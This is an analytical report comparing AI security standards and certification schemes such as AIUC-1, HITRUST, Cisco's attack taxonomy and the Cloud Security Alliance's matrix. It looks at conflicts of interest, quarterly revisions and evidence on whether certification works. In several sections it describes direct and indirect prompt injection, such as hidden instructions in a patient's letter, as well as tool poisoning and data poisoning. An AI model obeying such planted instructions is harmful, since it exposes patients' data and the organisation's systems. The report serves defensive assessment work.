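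More auditors have joined the scheme. Sensiba (2026) announced its full accreditation on 4 November, and the British Standards Institution offers an *AIUC Agentic AI Certification*. In October AIUC joined with the AICPA, the American accountants' body that governs SOC 2. The Professions Cloud's *AICPA's New AI Assurance (SOC 2 + AIUC-1)* (2026) describes the result as a combined assurance for AI agents. The combination makes sense because SOC 2 covers much of the ordinary security that AIUC-1 deliberately omits. Bramwell's *AICPA, AIUC Team on AI Assurance Certification* (2026) reports that the partners call it the first comprehensive, independent review of business risk from AI systems and agents. HITRUST has certified the security of AI systems since 2024, so the claim to be first depends on the new review being more comprehensive.

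A certificate also covers only the agent the supplier submits. Zeltser objects that AIUC-1 never defines "AI agent", which leaves the supplier to decide what counts as one and which tools and data flows to include. AIUC proposed a definition in its July filing, but for the Financial Stability Board's glossary rather than for AIUC-1. It defined an agent roughly as software that pursues a goal set by someone else and can choose, order and carry out actions with some autonomy. Even a definition in AIUC-1 would not stop a supplier from submitting its simplest agent.

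Even a well-chosen scope doesn't cover how the customer sets up the agent. AIUC tells banks that a provider's certificate doesn't show that an agent is properly configured in the bank's own environment. Similarly, if a clinic bought a certified agent and gave it access to every patient's record, the certificate wouldn't cover that arrangement.

### Cisco's catalogue of attacks

Cisco released its Integrated AI Security and Safety Framework on 16 December 2025, according to Axios' *Cisco lays out new framework for securing AI* (2025). Unlike Google and Databricks, Cisco starts with the attacker. The framework's top level consists of the attacker's objectives. The second level covers techniques for achieving them, and the third covers sub-techniques, which are specific versions of those techniques. In their joint announcement for Cisco and AIUC, Chang, Anderson and colleagues suggest that executives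 work with the objectives and security leads with the techniques.

*Cisco Integrated AI Security and Safety Framework Report* (Chang, Saade and colleagues, 2025) covers harmful or deceptive output, tampering with models and data, attacks on a running system such as prompt injection and the misuse of tools, and risks that arise where several systems work together. Cisco's *The New Baseline for AI Security* presents this as one of the first attempts at a complete classification. The breadth suits agents, because the same attack can involve both harmful text and a stolen password. Cisco has a commercial interest in this area and publishes the taxonomy on the site of AI Defense, its AI security product.

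A catalogue of attacks helps a security team decide which threats to focus on, but an assessor needs safeguards to examine, which AIUC-1 can supply. Cisco has become a technical contributor to the standard, alongside MITRE, the Cloud Security Alliance and a Stanford laboratory on trustworthy AI. Chang, Anderson and colleagues promise that AIUC-1 will incorporate the risks in Cisco's framework and map each one to specific requirements.

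### One attack and three requirements

The announcement gives one worked example, which matches Cisco's technique AITech-1.1 (direct prompt injection, the kind a user types) to AIUC-1's requirements B001, B002 and B005. In the table below, the second and third columns condense the July 2026 text, and the last column shows what an auditor could reasonably ask the hospital for.

| Requirement | Mandatory controls | Optional controls | Evidence from the hospital |
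|---|---|---|---|
| B001, outside testing of resistance to attack | A list of adversarial risks; tests at least every quarter; secure records; owners and deadlines for fixes | Coordination with other security tests | The last four test reports, and proof that someone fixed a serious finding |
| B002, detecting adversarial input | Monitoring and alerts; logs and a response procedure; a review every quarter | Detection before the model reads the input; links to existing security tools | An alert from a test attack, the log entry and the record of who dealt with it |
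| B005, filtering input in real time | Automated moderation before input reaches the model | Written reasons for the chosen settings; logs of flagged prompts; periodic checks of the filter's accuracy | The filter's settings in the live system, and a demonstration that it blocks a hostile message |

As the last row of the table shows, checking how well the filter works, including how often it misses an attack, is optional. The hospital could therefore meet B005 with a filter whose error rate nobody knows. The quarterly tests under B001 ought to reveal a very bad filter, but they may not show whether the filter or the model itself stopped a given attack, which would matter as soon as the hospital changed its model.

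B001's title refers to third-party testing, but its text requires only a testing programme. AIUC runs technical tests for the certificate, so the auditor may be examining the work of the company that accredited it. B001 also lists NIST's 2023 classification of attacks as a suggested starting point, although NIST published a new edition in 2025, which AIUC cites in its filing.

Chang, Anderson and colleagues write that the three requirements together "actively mitigate" direct prompt injection. This is generous, because testing finds weaknesses and monitoring detects attempts, but only the filter necessarily screens input before it reaches the model. If the filter fails, other AIUC-1 requirements limit the damage: A003 restricts the data an agent can open, B006 keeps it within its authorised actions, and D003 restricts its tools. An auditor who relied only on Cisco's example could approve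 the hospital's filters without asking why the agent is allowed to change addresses.

The hospital's letter, by contrast, contains an indirect injection. All three requirements could help against it, provided the hospital applied them to attachments as well as typed messages. B005 doesn't mention attachments or documents that the agent fetches itself. A competent auditor would ask about them, but the wording doesn't require it.

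The Cloud Security Alliance listed the lack of a specific control on prompt injection as one of the few real gaps in AIUC-1. This seems to conflict with B001 and B002, which both name the attack. The Alliance may have been looking for a control that prevents injection rather than one that tests for it or detects it. The disagreement is a reason to read the matched texts as well as the totals.

Cisco and AIUC promised a full crosswalk "once ready". According to ai-era.pages.dev's *AIUC-1*, an unofficial wiki, AIUC now publishes crosswalks to Cisco's framework, IBM's AI Risk Atlas and two OWASP documents, among others. The wiki praises AIUC-1 for keeping so many crosswalks current. A crosswalk is only as useful as its individual matches, and the Cisco example suggests that readers should check each match for missing limits on what the agent can do.

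### Who bears the cost of a bad certificate

arc42's *AIUC-1*, an entry on a site about software quality, includes the standard because the subject matters, but cautions that one small company drives it. Neely (2026), in *AIUC $40m*, reports that this company has raised $40 million. Its investors presumably expect it to sell a great many certificates and policies.

Zeltser objects that AIUC writes the standard, accredits the auditors, runs the technical tests, issues the certificates and sells the insurance that a certificate makes possible. He cites Zack Korman's argument that this creates a conflict of interest at every step. According to Schellman, AIUC also helps applicants close their gaps before testing them, which gives it a reason to hope that any safeguards it helped design will work.

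Some of this is ordinary, since the organisation under assessment also pays for its SOC 2 report, ISO certificate and HITRUST assessment, and usually chooses the auditor. HITRUST also combines several of these roles, but AIUC carries out the attacks itself and insures the result as well. SOC 2 and ISO/IEC 42001 are backed by outside bodies, whereas AIUC-1's status as a standard depends largely on AIUC's own authority.

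Zeltser compares the arrangement with credit ratings before the 2008 financial crisis, when the companies that issued debt paid the agencies that rated it, which contributed to inflated ratings. AIUC's founders reply that their insurance gives them the opposite incentive. AIUC loses money if an agent it has certified and insured causes a loss. This is a real difference from the rating agencies, which did not have to compensate investors whenever a rating proved wrong.

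AIUC profits from leniency when the income from an extra certificate exceeds the expected cost of the added claims. That cost is the share of such customers that AIUC insures, multiplied by the added chance of a claim and by the part of the loss that AIUC bears. As an invented example, suppose that passing a doubtful agent earns AIUC $50,000 a year, and that the agent's weakness adds two percentage points to the yearly chance of a $5 million claim. If AIUC insured every such agent and bore the whole loss, leniency would cost it an average of $100,000 a year per agent, twice what it earned. If only one in four of these customers bought the insurance, the average cost would fall to $25,000, and leniency would be profitable. Passing risk on to another insurer would reduce the cost further.

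An insurer can also protect itself without being strict about certificates, by charging more to cover a weak agent, capping the payout or excluding certain losses. Neely argues that the premium becomes the audit, because an underwriter who prices data leaks disciplines a company faster than a framework does. That may be true for the company that pays the premium, but the neighbouring clinic sees the same certificate whether the supplier paid a low premium or a high one. Neely advises asking who underwrites a system and what they excluded, which is sensible because the certificate leaves this information out.

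Not every failure leads to a claim, either. If the patient never learns that a stranger has the test results, AIUC pays nothing. The insurance argument works best for large, visible losses, such as an agent deleting a customer's database. It is weakest for unnoticed leaks of personal data, which the hospital has most reason to fear from prompt injection.

AIUC warns regulators in its filing that reliance on a few assurance providers or testing methods can itself produce "correlated false confidence". The warning applies to AIUC-1, because one company runs its recurring technical tests. If those tests omitted some kind of attack, many certified agents and insured AIUC customers could share the weakness. AIUC has a strong reason to keep the tests up to date, since a single new attack could bring many claims at once. The risk of a shared weakness is also a good reason for buyers to want tests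 from a second firm.

The consortium that helps shape the standard provides some counterweight. Its members include more than 250 corporate security leaders, most of whom presumably buy agents and would suffer from a lax standard. But suppliers can join too, and KPMG announced its membership on the same day as its certificate. AIUC also discloses its commercial interest and says that certificates should inform a customer's judgement but never replace it.

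The insurance reply is sound but limited, and figures would make it more convincing. AIUC could publish how many certified agents it insures, how much of each loss it bears itself, how many applicants it has turned away and how many certificates it has withdrawn. Until then, customers know that AIUC has some reason to be strict, but not whether that reason outweighs its interest in selling more certificates.

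### Quarterly revisions and older certificates

AIUC revises the standard every quarter, to keep up with what AI can do, with new research and with real incidents, according to Sensiba. During 2026 the changes included these:

| Release | Changes |
|---|---|
| First quarter | Merged the requirement to document approvals into the one on accountability, and the requirement for transparency reports into the one on transparency policy; clarified other requirements; added controls for voice agents |
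| Second quarter | Concentrated on the Model Context Protocol (MCP), agents' permissions and risks from third parties |
| Third quarter (15 July) | Brought out the text with 51 active requirements |

The account of the voice controls comes from *AIUC-1 Explained*, a guide by Mindgard, the security company that had compiled recommendations for the British government. The theme of the second-quarter update comes from the unofficial wiki, which also links a new scoping questionnaire to the previous update.

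The July text requires agents to call only approved tools and MCP servers, and requires suppliers to authenticate whoever connects to those servers. It also includes an optional control to watch for unauthorised changes to an approved tool's definition. This guards against tool poisoning, which Databricks added to its list in the same year.

LatticeFlow's *AIUC-1 / AI Agent Standard* lists 49 controls in the January 2026 version, while the July text has 51 requirements. The two additions are probably A008, on preventing leaks of passwords and keys, and B010, on avoiding known vulnerabilities in the code an agent writes, because these have the highest numbers in their domains. Both are especially relevant to coding agents. An agent that leaves a working password in a file can do serious harm even if no attacker tricked it, and a standard designed around chat might easily omit this risk.

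The mergers can also make older crosswalks misleading. A supplier still has to document its approvals, but that duty has moved from E007, now retired, to E004. Anyone using a crosswalk made before the merger could wrongly conclude that AIUC had dropped the duty. Overlap figures go out of date too. The Cloud Security Alliance's comparison, for instance, uses the second-quarter text, which the July release has replaced.

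Frequent revision is still better than going out of date like Microsoft's 2021 assessment, which has no entry on prompt injection. But it means that "AIUC-1 certified" has no fixed meaning. A coding agent supplier that passed its audit in February 2026, against the January text, could stay certified until February 2027 without being audited against A008 or B010. A competitor that passed in August would have been audited against both, if they applied to its agent, but would have the same certificate.

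According to the wiki, a claim of certification is current to the latest quarterly revision. That overstates what the certificate shows if, as Zeltser says, it reflects only the annual audit. The quarterly tests may well use newer attacks, so they can show that an agent's behaviour has kept up, but they don't re-examine the supplier's code, settings and policies. A buyer should therefore ask for the dates of the release the auditor used, the audit and the most recent test. On a quarterly schedule, another release was due in October, so even a certificate from August may not match the current text.

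The agent can change faster than the standard. AIUC advises banks to reassess the affected parts of a system after a change to its model, instructions, tools, permissions, memory or approval limits, among other things, but the certificate doesn't require this. The standard does require formal approval for changes such as a new model, new guardrails or a different user workflow, and internal tests before those changes go live, but it doesn't list a new tool among them. If the hospital gave its certified agent the power in March to change addresses, it could reasonably treat that as a change of workflow and test it. It could also decide that the workflow hadn't changed, and an outsider might not review that decision until the next annual audit.

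## How individual items changed from 2021 to 2026

AIUC's quarterly revisions are fairly easy to follow because one company publishes every version. Following a safeguard from one organisation's document to another's is harder because its name, number and sometimes its purpose differ. Keeping a list of trusted data sources and logging a system's inputs and outputs are useful safeguards to compare across documents because most of the frameworks contain some version of them.

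### A list of trusted data sources

An organisation that knows where its data came from is more likely to keep poisoned examples out of a model. The last column of the table gives the publisher's instructions for assessors, if any.

| Version | Actor | Action | Frequency | Record | Test |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft, 2021 | Managers, for exceptions only | Collect data from trusted sources; keep a list of them up to date | None | The list; approved exceptions | None |
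| Databricks, 2024 | The platform's customer | Track where data came from and which data trained a model | None | The data's history | None |
| HITRUST, 2024 | "The organization" | Keep a catalogue of trusted sources | Review at least every six months | The catalogue | Look for evidence of the catalogue, using samples where possible |
| Cloud Security Alliance, 2026 | Whichever company is under audit | Document and trace data sources; disclose them as the law requires | None | Documents on the data's origin and path | Fourteen checks for application providers |
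| AIUC-1, January 2026 | – | No such requirement | – | – | – |

HITRUST's version is the closest to Microsoft's. Microsoft wanted organisations to keep the catalogue updated, and HITRUST specifies how often. HITRUST also requires the catalogue to cover data used for three purposes: training, testing and validating models; fine-tuning, which means training an existing model further; and retrieval-augmented generation, in which software looks up documents and adds them to the prompt, as the hospital's assistant does when it reads a patient's record.

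In 2021 Microsoft was concerned about what a model learned from. With this third use, the list also covers what a model reads while running, because the passages HITRUST cites for its catalogue include Snowflake's advice on checking sources as a defence against indirect prompt injection.

HITRUST's version leaves out Microsoft's rule that data should come from trusted sources unless managers approve an exception. HITRUST's four elements require a catalogue and regular reviews of it, but they don't forbid unlisted sources or define what makes a source trustworthy. The hospital could list its patient portal, review the entry twice a year and meet all four elements, while anyone with a portal account could still write some of the sorting model's training data. HITRUST also has requirements for verifying the origin of AI assets and cleaning datasets, which might catch the problem.

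Databricks and the Cloud Security Alliance put more emphasis on tracing data than on checking whether it can be trusted. Tracing helps an organisation find out which models a poisoned dataset has affected, but it doesn't keep the dataset out. The Alliance addresses trust in a separate control on poisoning, where the auditor verifies that the application's data sources are validated. Its fourteen checks for the tracing control also cover topics such as encryption, staff training and deletion, which could take up most of an auditor's time.

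LatticeFlow's list of AIUC-1's January requirements includes no equivalent. The closest requirements are checks on the companies that supply models and a policy that tells customers how the supplier uses their data. The omission is understandable, since the typical applicant rents its language model. But an agent that reads shared folders or web pages also depends on those sources, and under AIUC-1 the protection has to come from input filters and limits on what the agent can do.

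### A log of inputs and outputs

The second safeguard changed more.

| Version | Actor | Action | Frequency | Record | Test |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft, 2021 | Management or a security representative, for reviews | Log and monitor AI systems and their components | Review "regularly" | Event and security logs; summary reports | None |
| Databricks, 2024 | The platform, once the customer sets it up | Record requests to a model and its responses | Every request | Tables of requests and responses | None |
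| HITRUST, 2024 | The AI system | Log all inputs and outputs | Every input and output | Six facts about each exchange | Review the system and how the organisation manages its logs |
| Cloud Security Alliance, 2026 | Whichever company is under audit | Log and monitor all inputs and outputs, both content and metadata | Every event | Details such as user, time and model version | Interviews, and eleven checks each for inputs and outputs |
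| AIUC-1, 2026 | The supplier | Log processes, actions and outputs "where permitted" | Every 12 months, presumably for renewing the evidence | Log entries; retention and access settings | Examine screenshots of code, settings or sample entries |

Microsoft's control states only that logging is vital, so a company that logged only server errors could argue that it had complied. HITRUST requires logs to record the exact input, its date and time, the user account, the source of the request, the exact output, and the model version. If a patient's letter contained hidden instructions, an investigator at the hospital could use these logs to find out who sent it, what it said, and what the assistant drafted in response. The version matters because a newer model might react differently to the same letter.

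HITRUST's logging requirement is more specific than Microsoft's guidance but covers less. Microsoft's guidance extends to storage, data pipelines and production servers, whereas HITRUST's six facts describe only what passes in and out of the model. They would not show that someone had overwritten the sorting model's file. A second HITRUST requirement covers monitoring data, models and settings for suspicious changes. A third requires the organisation to check inputs and outputs for signs of attack at least monthly. The single 2021 entry therefore corresponds to three HITRUST requirements, and comparing only the two logging items would understate HITRUST's coverage.

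AIUC-1's looser wording is better suited to agents because it covers the system's actions as well as its outputs. *Log model activity*, a page on myctrl.tools, reproduces the requirement. If the hospital's agent changed a patient's address, HITRUST's log would show the model's request if the hospital counted it as an output, but might not show whether the change went through. AIUC-1 covers the change itself. Its evidence is weaker, though, because a screenshot of the logging settings shows them at only one moment. AIUC-1 also makes protection against log tampering optional.

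The publishers also disagree about whether a log should contain the text itself. In the hospital's case, a full log is a second copy of patients' private messages. *C13 監視、ログ記録、異常検出 (Monitoring, Logging & Anomaly Detection)*, a Japanese edition of a chapter from OWASP's verification standard for AI, takes the opposite approach to HITRUST. By default, an organisation logs a hash of the input and metadata such as the time, user and model version, but not the prompt or the response. If the hospital still had a letter, an investigator could use the hash to confirm that it was the one the assistant read, but nobody could reconstruct a lost letter from the hash.

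Other publishers fall between these positions. The Cloud Security Alliance wants the content logged, but its auditors check that the logs don't capture sensitive personal data unless the AI function requires it and the organisation protects it. HITRUST wants organisations to sanitise logs according to their own policies, which is hard to reconcile with keeping the exact input. The draft AI logging standard ISO/IEC 24970 lists events that trigger a log entry, such as errors, unusual inputs and human interventions, and distinguishes required from recommended information. This may be a workable compromise, since an organisation can record more about a suspected attack than about an ordinary request for an appointment.

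### Five outcomes for an item

These comparisons and a few others show five things that can happen to an item. The labels describe only differences between an earlier text and a later one. The later publisher may not have used the earlier text, and an item labelled "dropped" may not have been removed deliberately.

| Outcome | Earlier text | Later text |
|---|---|---|
| Kept almost unchanged | British code, 2025: document where public training data came from | European standard EN 304 223: nearly the same provision |
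| Made specific | Microsoft, 2021: logging is vital | HITRUST, 2024: log six facts about each exchange |
| Split among several parties | Microsoft, 2021: secure the processing pipelines | Cloud Security Alliance, 2026: the duty depends on who trains the model |
| Dropped | Microsoft, 2021: use cross-validation | AIUC-1, 2026: no counterpart |
| Newly added | No entry in 2021 | AIUC-1, 2026: restrict an agent's use of tools and have outsiders test it |

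A pipeline is the series of steps that turns raw data into a trained model. Microsoft wrote as if one organisation ran every step. The Cloud Security Alliance gives the auditor of an application provider two scenarios. If the provider only uses a finished model, as with the hospital's rented language model, the auditor checks whether the provider looked into the model company's security by reading contracts, certificates and audit reports. If the provider fine-tunes the model, it is directly responsible for securing that part of the training.

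This division is realistic, since the hospital can't inspect another company's training servers, but it leaves the hospital's auditor dependent on paperwork from someone else's audit. The Cloud Security Alliance's *AICMv1.1 Auditing Guidelines for Model Providers (MP)* (2026) partly address this by having the model company's auditor confirm that independent audits covered its training environments and data pipelines. That part of the system remains independently unchecked if the model company has never had such an audit.

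Cross-validation tests a model on data it hasn't seen. In the five-fold version, a hospital with 1,000 labelled messages would divide them into five groups of 200, train the sorting model on four groups and test it on the fifth. It would do this five times, with a different test group each time, and average the scores. A model that happened to suit one set of test messages would do badly on the others. Microsoft recommended the method, where computing power allowed, because models that fit their training data too closely are more likely to fail.

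None of the 49 AIUC-1 requirements in LatticeFlow's list concerns cross-validation, and none of HITRUST's 44 titles mentions it, although "Additional Training Data Measures" is broad enough to include something similar. Leaving it out is reasonable, because most data scientists would call it a matter of quality rather than security, and a company that rents its model has nothing to cross-validate. Cross-validation also conflicts with Microsoft's own advice on testing malware detectors, because it mixes older and newer programs.

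Dropping Microsoft's advice on subsets is harder to defend. Microsoft treated any part of a dataset as a separate dataset that needs its own description and review for sensitive data. If the hospital took only the messages sent to its cancer clinic, for example, a list of the senders would reveal a probable diagnosis even if the messages said nothing about illness. Neither HITRUST's titles nor AIUC-1's requirements mention subsets. A careful hospital might decide on its own to list the subset in the data inventory that HITRUST requires.

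The new items mostly concern systems that can take actions. HITRUST had requirements in 2024 for controlling changes to a language model's tools and for letting people intervene, and its documentation requirement explicitly covers agents and plugins. AIUC-1 goes further on tools. According to LatticeFlow, suppliers must prevent unauthorised tool calls and have qualified outsiders test the agent's use of tools at least every three months. AIUC-1 is weaker than HITRUST on human intervention because it makes that requirement optional.

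New items can be as vague as the 2021 entries. The control on agents in the Cloud Security Alliance's matrix reads, in full, "Establish security boundaries for agents." Almost any boundary could meet it. The auditing guidelines add some detail, such as inspecting the model's own safeguards and documented limits, but the control itself is no easier to test than Microsoft's statement that logging is vital.

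### Descent and correspondence

There is little evidence that the other items in the tables descend from Microsoft's. An item descends from another if its writer took it from there, directly or through a document in between. Two items can correspond, meaning that they call for much the same thing, without either descending from the other.

ETSI's adoption of the British code is a clear case of one document deriving from another. The code and the government's commissioned mapping also share the misspelling "ESLA", which suggests copying. Shared mistakes are better evidence of copying than shared good advice, because people are more likely to arrive independently at the same advice than at the same misspelling.

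The origins of HITRUST's two items are less certain. HITRUST lists OWASP, the US National Security Agency, ENISA, Databricks and Snowflake as sources that discuss trusted data sources. For logging, its list includes ISO/IEC 42001, several OWASP documents, British and American government guidance, Databricks and Snowflake. It doesn't cite Google or Microsoft for either item, and Microsoft's 2021 assessment isn't among its 21 sources. As with the threat register, even a citation wouldn't prove that an item was derived from the cited source.

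HITRUST could easily have arrived at a list of data sources like Microsoft's without copying it, if both teams started by listing an organisation's assets and then asked what an AI system adds. Microsoft adapted ISO/IEC 27001:2013, which has a control called "Inventory of assets", and HITRUST files its catalogue of data sources under a heading of the same name. Microsoft may also have influenced HITRUST indirectly, since some of the documents HITRUST consulted may have drawn on Microsoft's work, and a Microsoft employee belonged to HITRUST's working group. Microsoft's most distinctive mistakes, such as the versioning control that requires constant retraining, don't appear among HITRUST's titles, but this is only weak evidence that HITRUST worked independently, because a competent editor would have removed them.

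Similar wording doesn't prove that one framework drew on another either. FINOS's *Data Provenance and Source Vetting*, a control for generative AI in cloud services, requires data to come from "trusted, approved sources" to keep out malicious content and leaked sensitive data. Microsoft's entry has the same rule and almost the same two reasons for it. FINOS may have read Microsoft's entry, or may just have faced the same problem. An outsider can't tell which without a citation, a draft or an account from someone who was there.

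Crosswalks are even less help in tracing a standard's origins, because they are usually made after both documents exist. Open Security Architecture estimates that NIST's general security catalogue addresses the 243 controls in the first AI Controls Matrix by 74.4% on average, with only two weak matches. That estimate is useful to a company that already follows NIST, but the score would be the same whether or not the Alliance drew on NIST's catalogue. Cisco's mapping of prompt injection to three AIUC-1 requirements doesn't show where those requirements came from either, since they existed before the mapping. A company that says a standard is "based on" its framework should have better evidence than a crosswalk, such as a draft that changed after the company commented on it.

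### The price of a testable item

Rewriting an item so that an outsider can test it makes results comparable. If two suppliers have both met HITRUST's logging requirement, a clinic knows that an assessor looked for the same six facts at each. Two suppliers could both meet Microsoft's version even if one kept full records of every exchange and the other kept a list of server errors. Suppliers also benefit from the testable version, because they know in advance what to record and have less to argue about with the assessor.

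This leaves less room for judgement about the particular system. A hospital that kept its patients' messages out of its logs, in line with OWASP's default, would miss two of HITRUST's seven logging elements, the exact input and the exact output. That might still be the better choice, for instance if the hospital stored the messages securely elsewhere and could match them by their hashes, but an assessor who scored only the seven elements would have to mark it down.

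Some properties also leave no record of their own. A dated review shows that somebody opened the logs that month, but not whether that person would have recognised an attack, and a catalogue of the sources the hospital calls trusted doesn't establish that they deserve it. Assessors tend to check what they can document, and can lose sight of the original aim. For example, a Cloud Security Alliance control says that training data should be varied and relevant to the model's intended use, which is sensible but difficult to judge. The control's seven checks for application providers mostly concern information for users, privacy rules and feedback. Only the last mentions the relevance of the data, and none has the auditor examine the training data.

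In its guidelines for model providers, the Alliance tells auditors to adapt their procedures and rely on professional experience. This is meant to leave some room for judgement, but it makes results harder to compare. Under the robustness criteria in Germany's AIC4, the auditor instead checks the provider's own written analysis. The hospital could write such an analysis of its logs, explaining why it leaves out the text and showing how it would investigate a hostile letter without it.

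The exchange seems worthwhile for logging. Whatever a system does, investigators need facts such as the time, the account and the model version, and an assessor can check them easily. The exchange seems less worthwhile for data sources, where the difficult part was always deciding whom to trust. An assessor could recover some of what the rewriting lost by picking a dataset the hospital used, finding its source in the catalogue, and asking who decided to trust that source and why.

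## Whether certified systems are more secure

A hospital could meet every requirement in a well-written standard and still lose patient records to a letter written to attack its AI system. The standard might omit that attack, the assessor might have passed evidence that another would have failed, or the safeguards might be in place but not stop much. Researchers have studied gaps in the frameworks and disagreement between assessors, mostly on small samples. Customers most want to know whether certified systems suffer fewer incidents, but the main evidence is one certifier's figures about its own clients.

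### Attacks that the frameworks leave out

*Security Considerations for Multi-agent Systems* (Nguyen, Ndebugre and Arremsetty, 2026) scored 16 frameworks from 1 to 3 on each of 193 threats to systems in which several AI agents share memory, use tools and delegate tasks to one another. It treated an average of 2 as the minimum to expect. OWASP's guidance for agents did best, with 65.3% coverage. The frameworks scored lowest, averaging 1.231, on risks that arise because agents behave differently from one run to the next. Five threats had no coverage in any framework.

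OWASP's 65.3% seems inconsistent with the paper's other main finding, that no framework covers a majority of any category. The two would be consistent if the percentage is the average score divided by the maximum of 3. OWASP's average would then be 1.96, just short of the minimum, but a framework that ignored every threat would still score 33%. If the scale were adjusted so that such a framework scored zero, OWASP would score about 48%.

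Some of the 193 threats would matter to the hospital even with a single agent. One is approval fatigue, where an overloaded nurse stops reading the drafts. Another is an approval screen that says "Update customer record" when the action is a direct change to a live database. A standard that only requires human approval does not cover either threat.

The way the team built its list of threats partly explains the low scores. Nguyen and colleagues had generative AI propose about 1,700 threats and explain why each differed from risks that NIST had already documented. One certified professional did the initial review. This is a sensible way to find new problems, but older documents will naturally leave out threats that were chosen for being new. Some of the threats are also theoretical, and the team was still surveying the literature on each one when it published. The study is therefore a better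 guide to what the frameworks omit about multi-agent systems than to how many known attacks would get past a certified system.

*Quantifying Security Vulnerabilities* (2025) reports an even worse-sounding result, that NIST's AI Risk Management Framework leaves 69.23% of identified risks unaddressed, but it uses a different definition of a gap. Five researchers went line by line through NIST's framework, the British data protection regulator's AI toolkit, and ALTAI, the European self-assessment questionnaire. They looked for recommendations that could weaken security if followed as written, and rated each for probability and severity. They found 136, which four industry experts then checked. The researchers agreed closely, scoring between 0.84 and 0.90 on a measure that corrects for chance agreement and has a maximum of 1.

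The 69.23% is a share of the flaws that the researchers found in NIST's text, not a share of known attacks. A document with three flaws, two of them unresolved, would get the same percentage as one with 300 flaws and 200 unresolved. None of the three documents was meant as a security standard. The paper acknowledges this, and mainly criticises organisations for using them as if they were. It also cites earlier work that found 148 issues in three ordinary digital compliance standards, so the AI documents may not be unusually bad.

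Coverage of agents is a clearer gap. *The Eticas AI Risk Taxonomy* (2026) compares publication dates and finds that every binding framework it examined was completed before or while agents came into wide use. In July 2026 it counted only AIUC-1, the Cloud Security Alliance's profile for agents, OWASP's documents and IBM's AI Risk Atlas as covering agents directly. HITRUST expanded its coverage of them that October. A supplier that has only an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate for an agent needs a second assessment against one of the newer documents.

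HITRUST says it covers over 97% of the attack techniques it observed in early 2026, which looks far better than any of these figures. According to TechIntelPro, the review behind that figure drew on 259 real breaches and nearly 400,000 indicators from two MITRE catalogues, ATT&CK for ordinary attacks and ATLAS for attacks on AI. But Chang and colleagues point out that ATLAS relies on documented attacks and has gaps on content safety, attacks that use images or sound, and systems of agents. NIST's taxonomy has gaps too, since *Securing AI Systems* (2025) adds code injection and hostile fine-tuning to the attacks NIST lists. A standard can therefore cover nearly every attack in a catalogue and still miss attacks that concern an agent's owner.

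The high and low figures are compatible because HITRUST counts techniques that attackers have used, while Nguyen and colleagues include threats that attackers may not have tried yet. The hospital should give more weight to observed attacks when it secures its current assistant, and consult the longer list before it connects the assistant to other agents.

Even a complete list of attacks would not show whether the safeguards work. *Agents of Chaos* (2026) collects 284 attacks on agents and 452 safeguards from 98 sources, along with 660 cases in which a source links a safeguard to an attack. Only 278 of those links count as directly assessed, and only 32 of the 278 showed strong coverage, which is less than 5% of all 660. Garraghan's review for the British government found a similar shortage of tests in 2024. Assessors can confirm that a safeguard exists, but for most of these pairs they would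 have little evidence that it stops the attack.

According to The Hacker News (2025), attackers compromised the Ultralytics AI library in December 2024 by getting into its build system and adding malicious code after code review but before publication. Organisations that scanned their software components and kept full lists of them still installed the bad version. The Hacker News presents this as a case of compliance without security, but it names no certified company among the victims. The case is therefore better evidence of a gap in common safeguards than of a failed certificate.

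### Whether two assessors would reach the same result

Researchers can hardly measure agreement among AI auditors because so few audits follow a settled procedure. *A Chain Is Only as Strong as Its Weakest Link* (2026) reviews published audits of how the parts of AI systems work together. More than 66% are concepts or proposals, and over half don't specify who the auditor should be. In American aviation certification, by contrast, outside auditors must complete specified training in a particular quality standard.

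Vague requirements make auditors more likely to disagree. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026) notes that ISO/IEC 42001 never mentions hallucinations, in which a model makes things up. Under the closest control, organisations define and document their own verification measures, so two competent auditors could apply it correctly and accept very different tests.

Huang, Halak and Kang (2026), in *A Deterministic and Auditable AI Security Risk Assessment Framework*, tried to take as much judgement as possible out of the process. Their system, published in October, works in three steps:

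1. An assessor looks in specified files for evidence of each control and scores it from 0 to 3. For instance, a file that fixes the exact version of every software component is evidence of version control.
2. Software combines the scores into a strength for each safeguard listed in ATLAS. It takes the lower of two numbers, the weakest mandatory control and the strongest alternative control.
3. For each attack technique, the software works out how feasible the attack is, again from 0 to 3. If a core safeguard is missing, the attack gets a 3, however good the other safeguards are.

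The last rule is much stricter than HITRUST's averaging. Huang and colleagues also ran 302 automated proofs on the rules, which established, for example, that every set of scores produces a result and that improving a control never makes an attack look easier. The proofs show that the rules are consistent with one another but can't show whether they describe real attacks correctly.

The team tried the system on five open-source projects. Only 15 of its 62 controls leave evidence in a public code repository, because the rest depend on things like contracts, internal reviews and emergency drills. Those 15 controls relate to 54 attack techniques. The team then recalculated the results as if each project had raised up to eight of the controls to the top score. In the table, a lower total is better, and the worst possible is 324.

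| Project | Total before | Total after | Techniques rated 2 or 3 before | Techniques rated 2 or 3 after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| KServe | 198 | 184 | 52% | 52% |
| vLLM | 232 | 210 | 69% | 65% |
| TorchServe | 268 | 230 | 93% | 83% |
| Ultralytics | 298 | 256 | 98% | 83% |
| Cassava example | 324 | 266 | 100% | 83% |

Every total fell, but every project still had at least one technique at the highest feasibility, because a core safeguard outside the eight controls was missing. The cassava example, a demonstration project, got the worst possible total because the assessor found no evidence of any control, and the system scores missing evidence as a missing control. This rule is cautious, but a poor total may only mean that a project keeps its records elsewhere.

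The most informative part of the study for an auditor is a small test of agreement, in which a second assessor scored the same 15 controls for KServe and vLLM from the same files. The two assessors gave identical scores in 18 of 30 cases (60%) and were within one level of each other in 29. Huang and colleagues conclude that such differences are unlikely to dominate the results.

Their published scores give some reason to doubt this. In seven of the 12 disagreements, only one assessor gave a 0, so they disagreed about whether the control existed. Under the third rule, a single 0 can raise an attack to the highest feasibility. For KServe, the assessors agreed on only seven of 15 controls. One found no vulnerability scanning there, while the other scored its scanning 2 out of 3. Many disagreements arose where a document described a practice but no file showed that anyone enforced it.

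The sample is tiny, with two assessors and two projects, but it suggests that fixed rules don't remove judgement from an assessment, because somebody has to score the evidence before applying them. The rules do make it easy to find the exact score in dispute, which is much harder with an auditor's general opinion.

Automated tests can go further but cover less. *AI Bill of Materials and Beyond* (Nathanson, Lee and colleagues, 2025) describes three pilots at Johns Hopkins University's Applied Physics Laboratory that began with documents and ended with tests. In the first, the team designed a detailed form for recording what an AI model contains and how its makers trained it. The team found that a complete form didn't mean anyone understood the model's security, and that many answers relied on publishers' statements that nobody could verify. In the second, the team tried the form on the laboratory's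 own AI platform and on Meta's Llama 3.3 models. Many questions asked for information that the publisher had never released.

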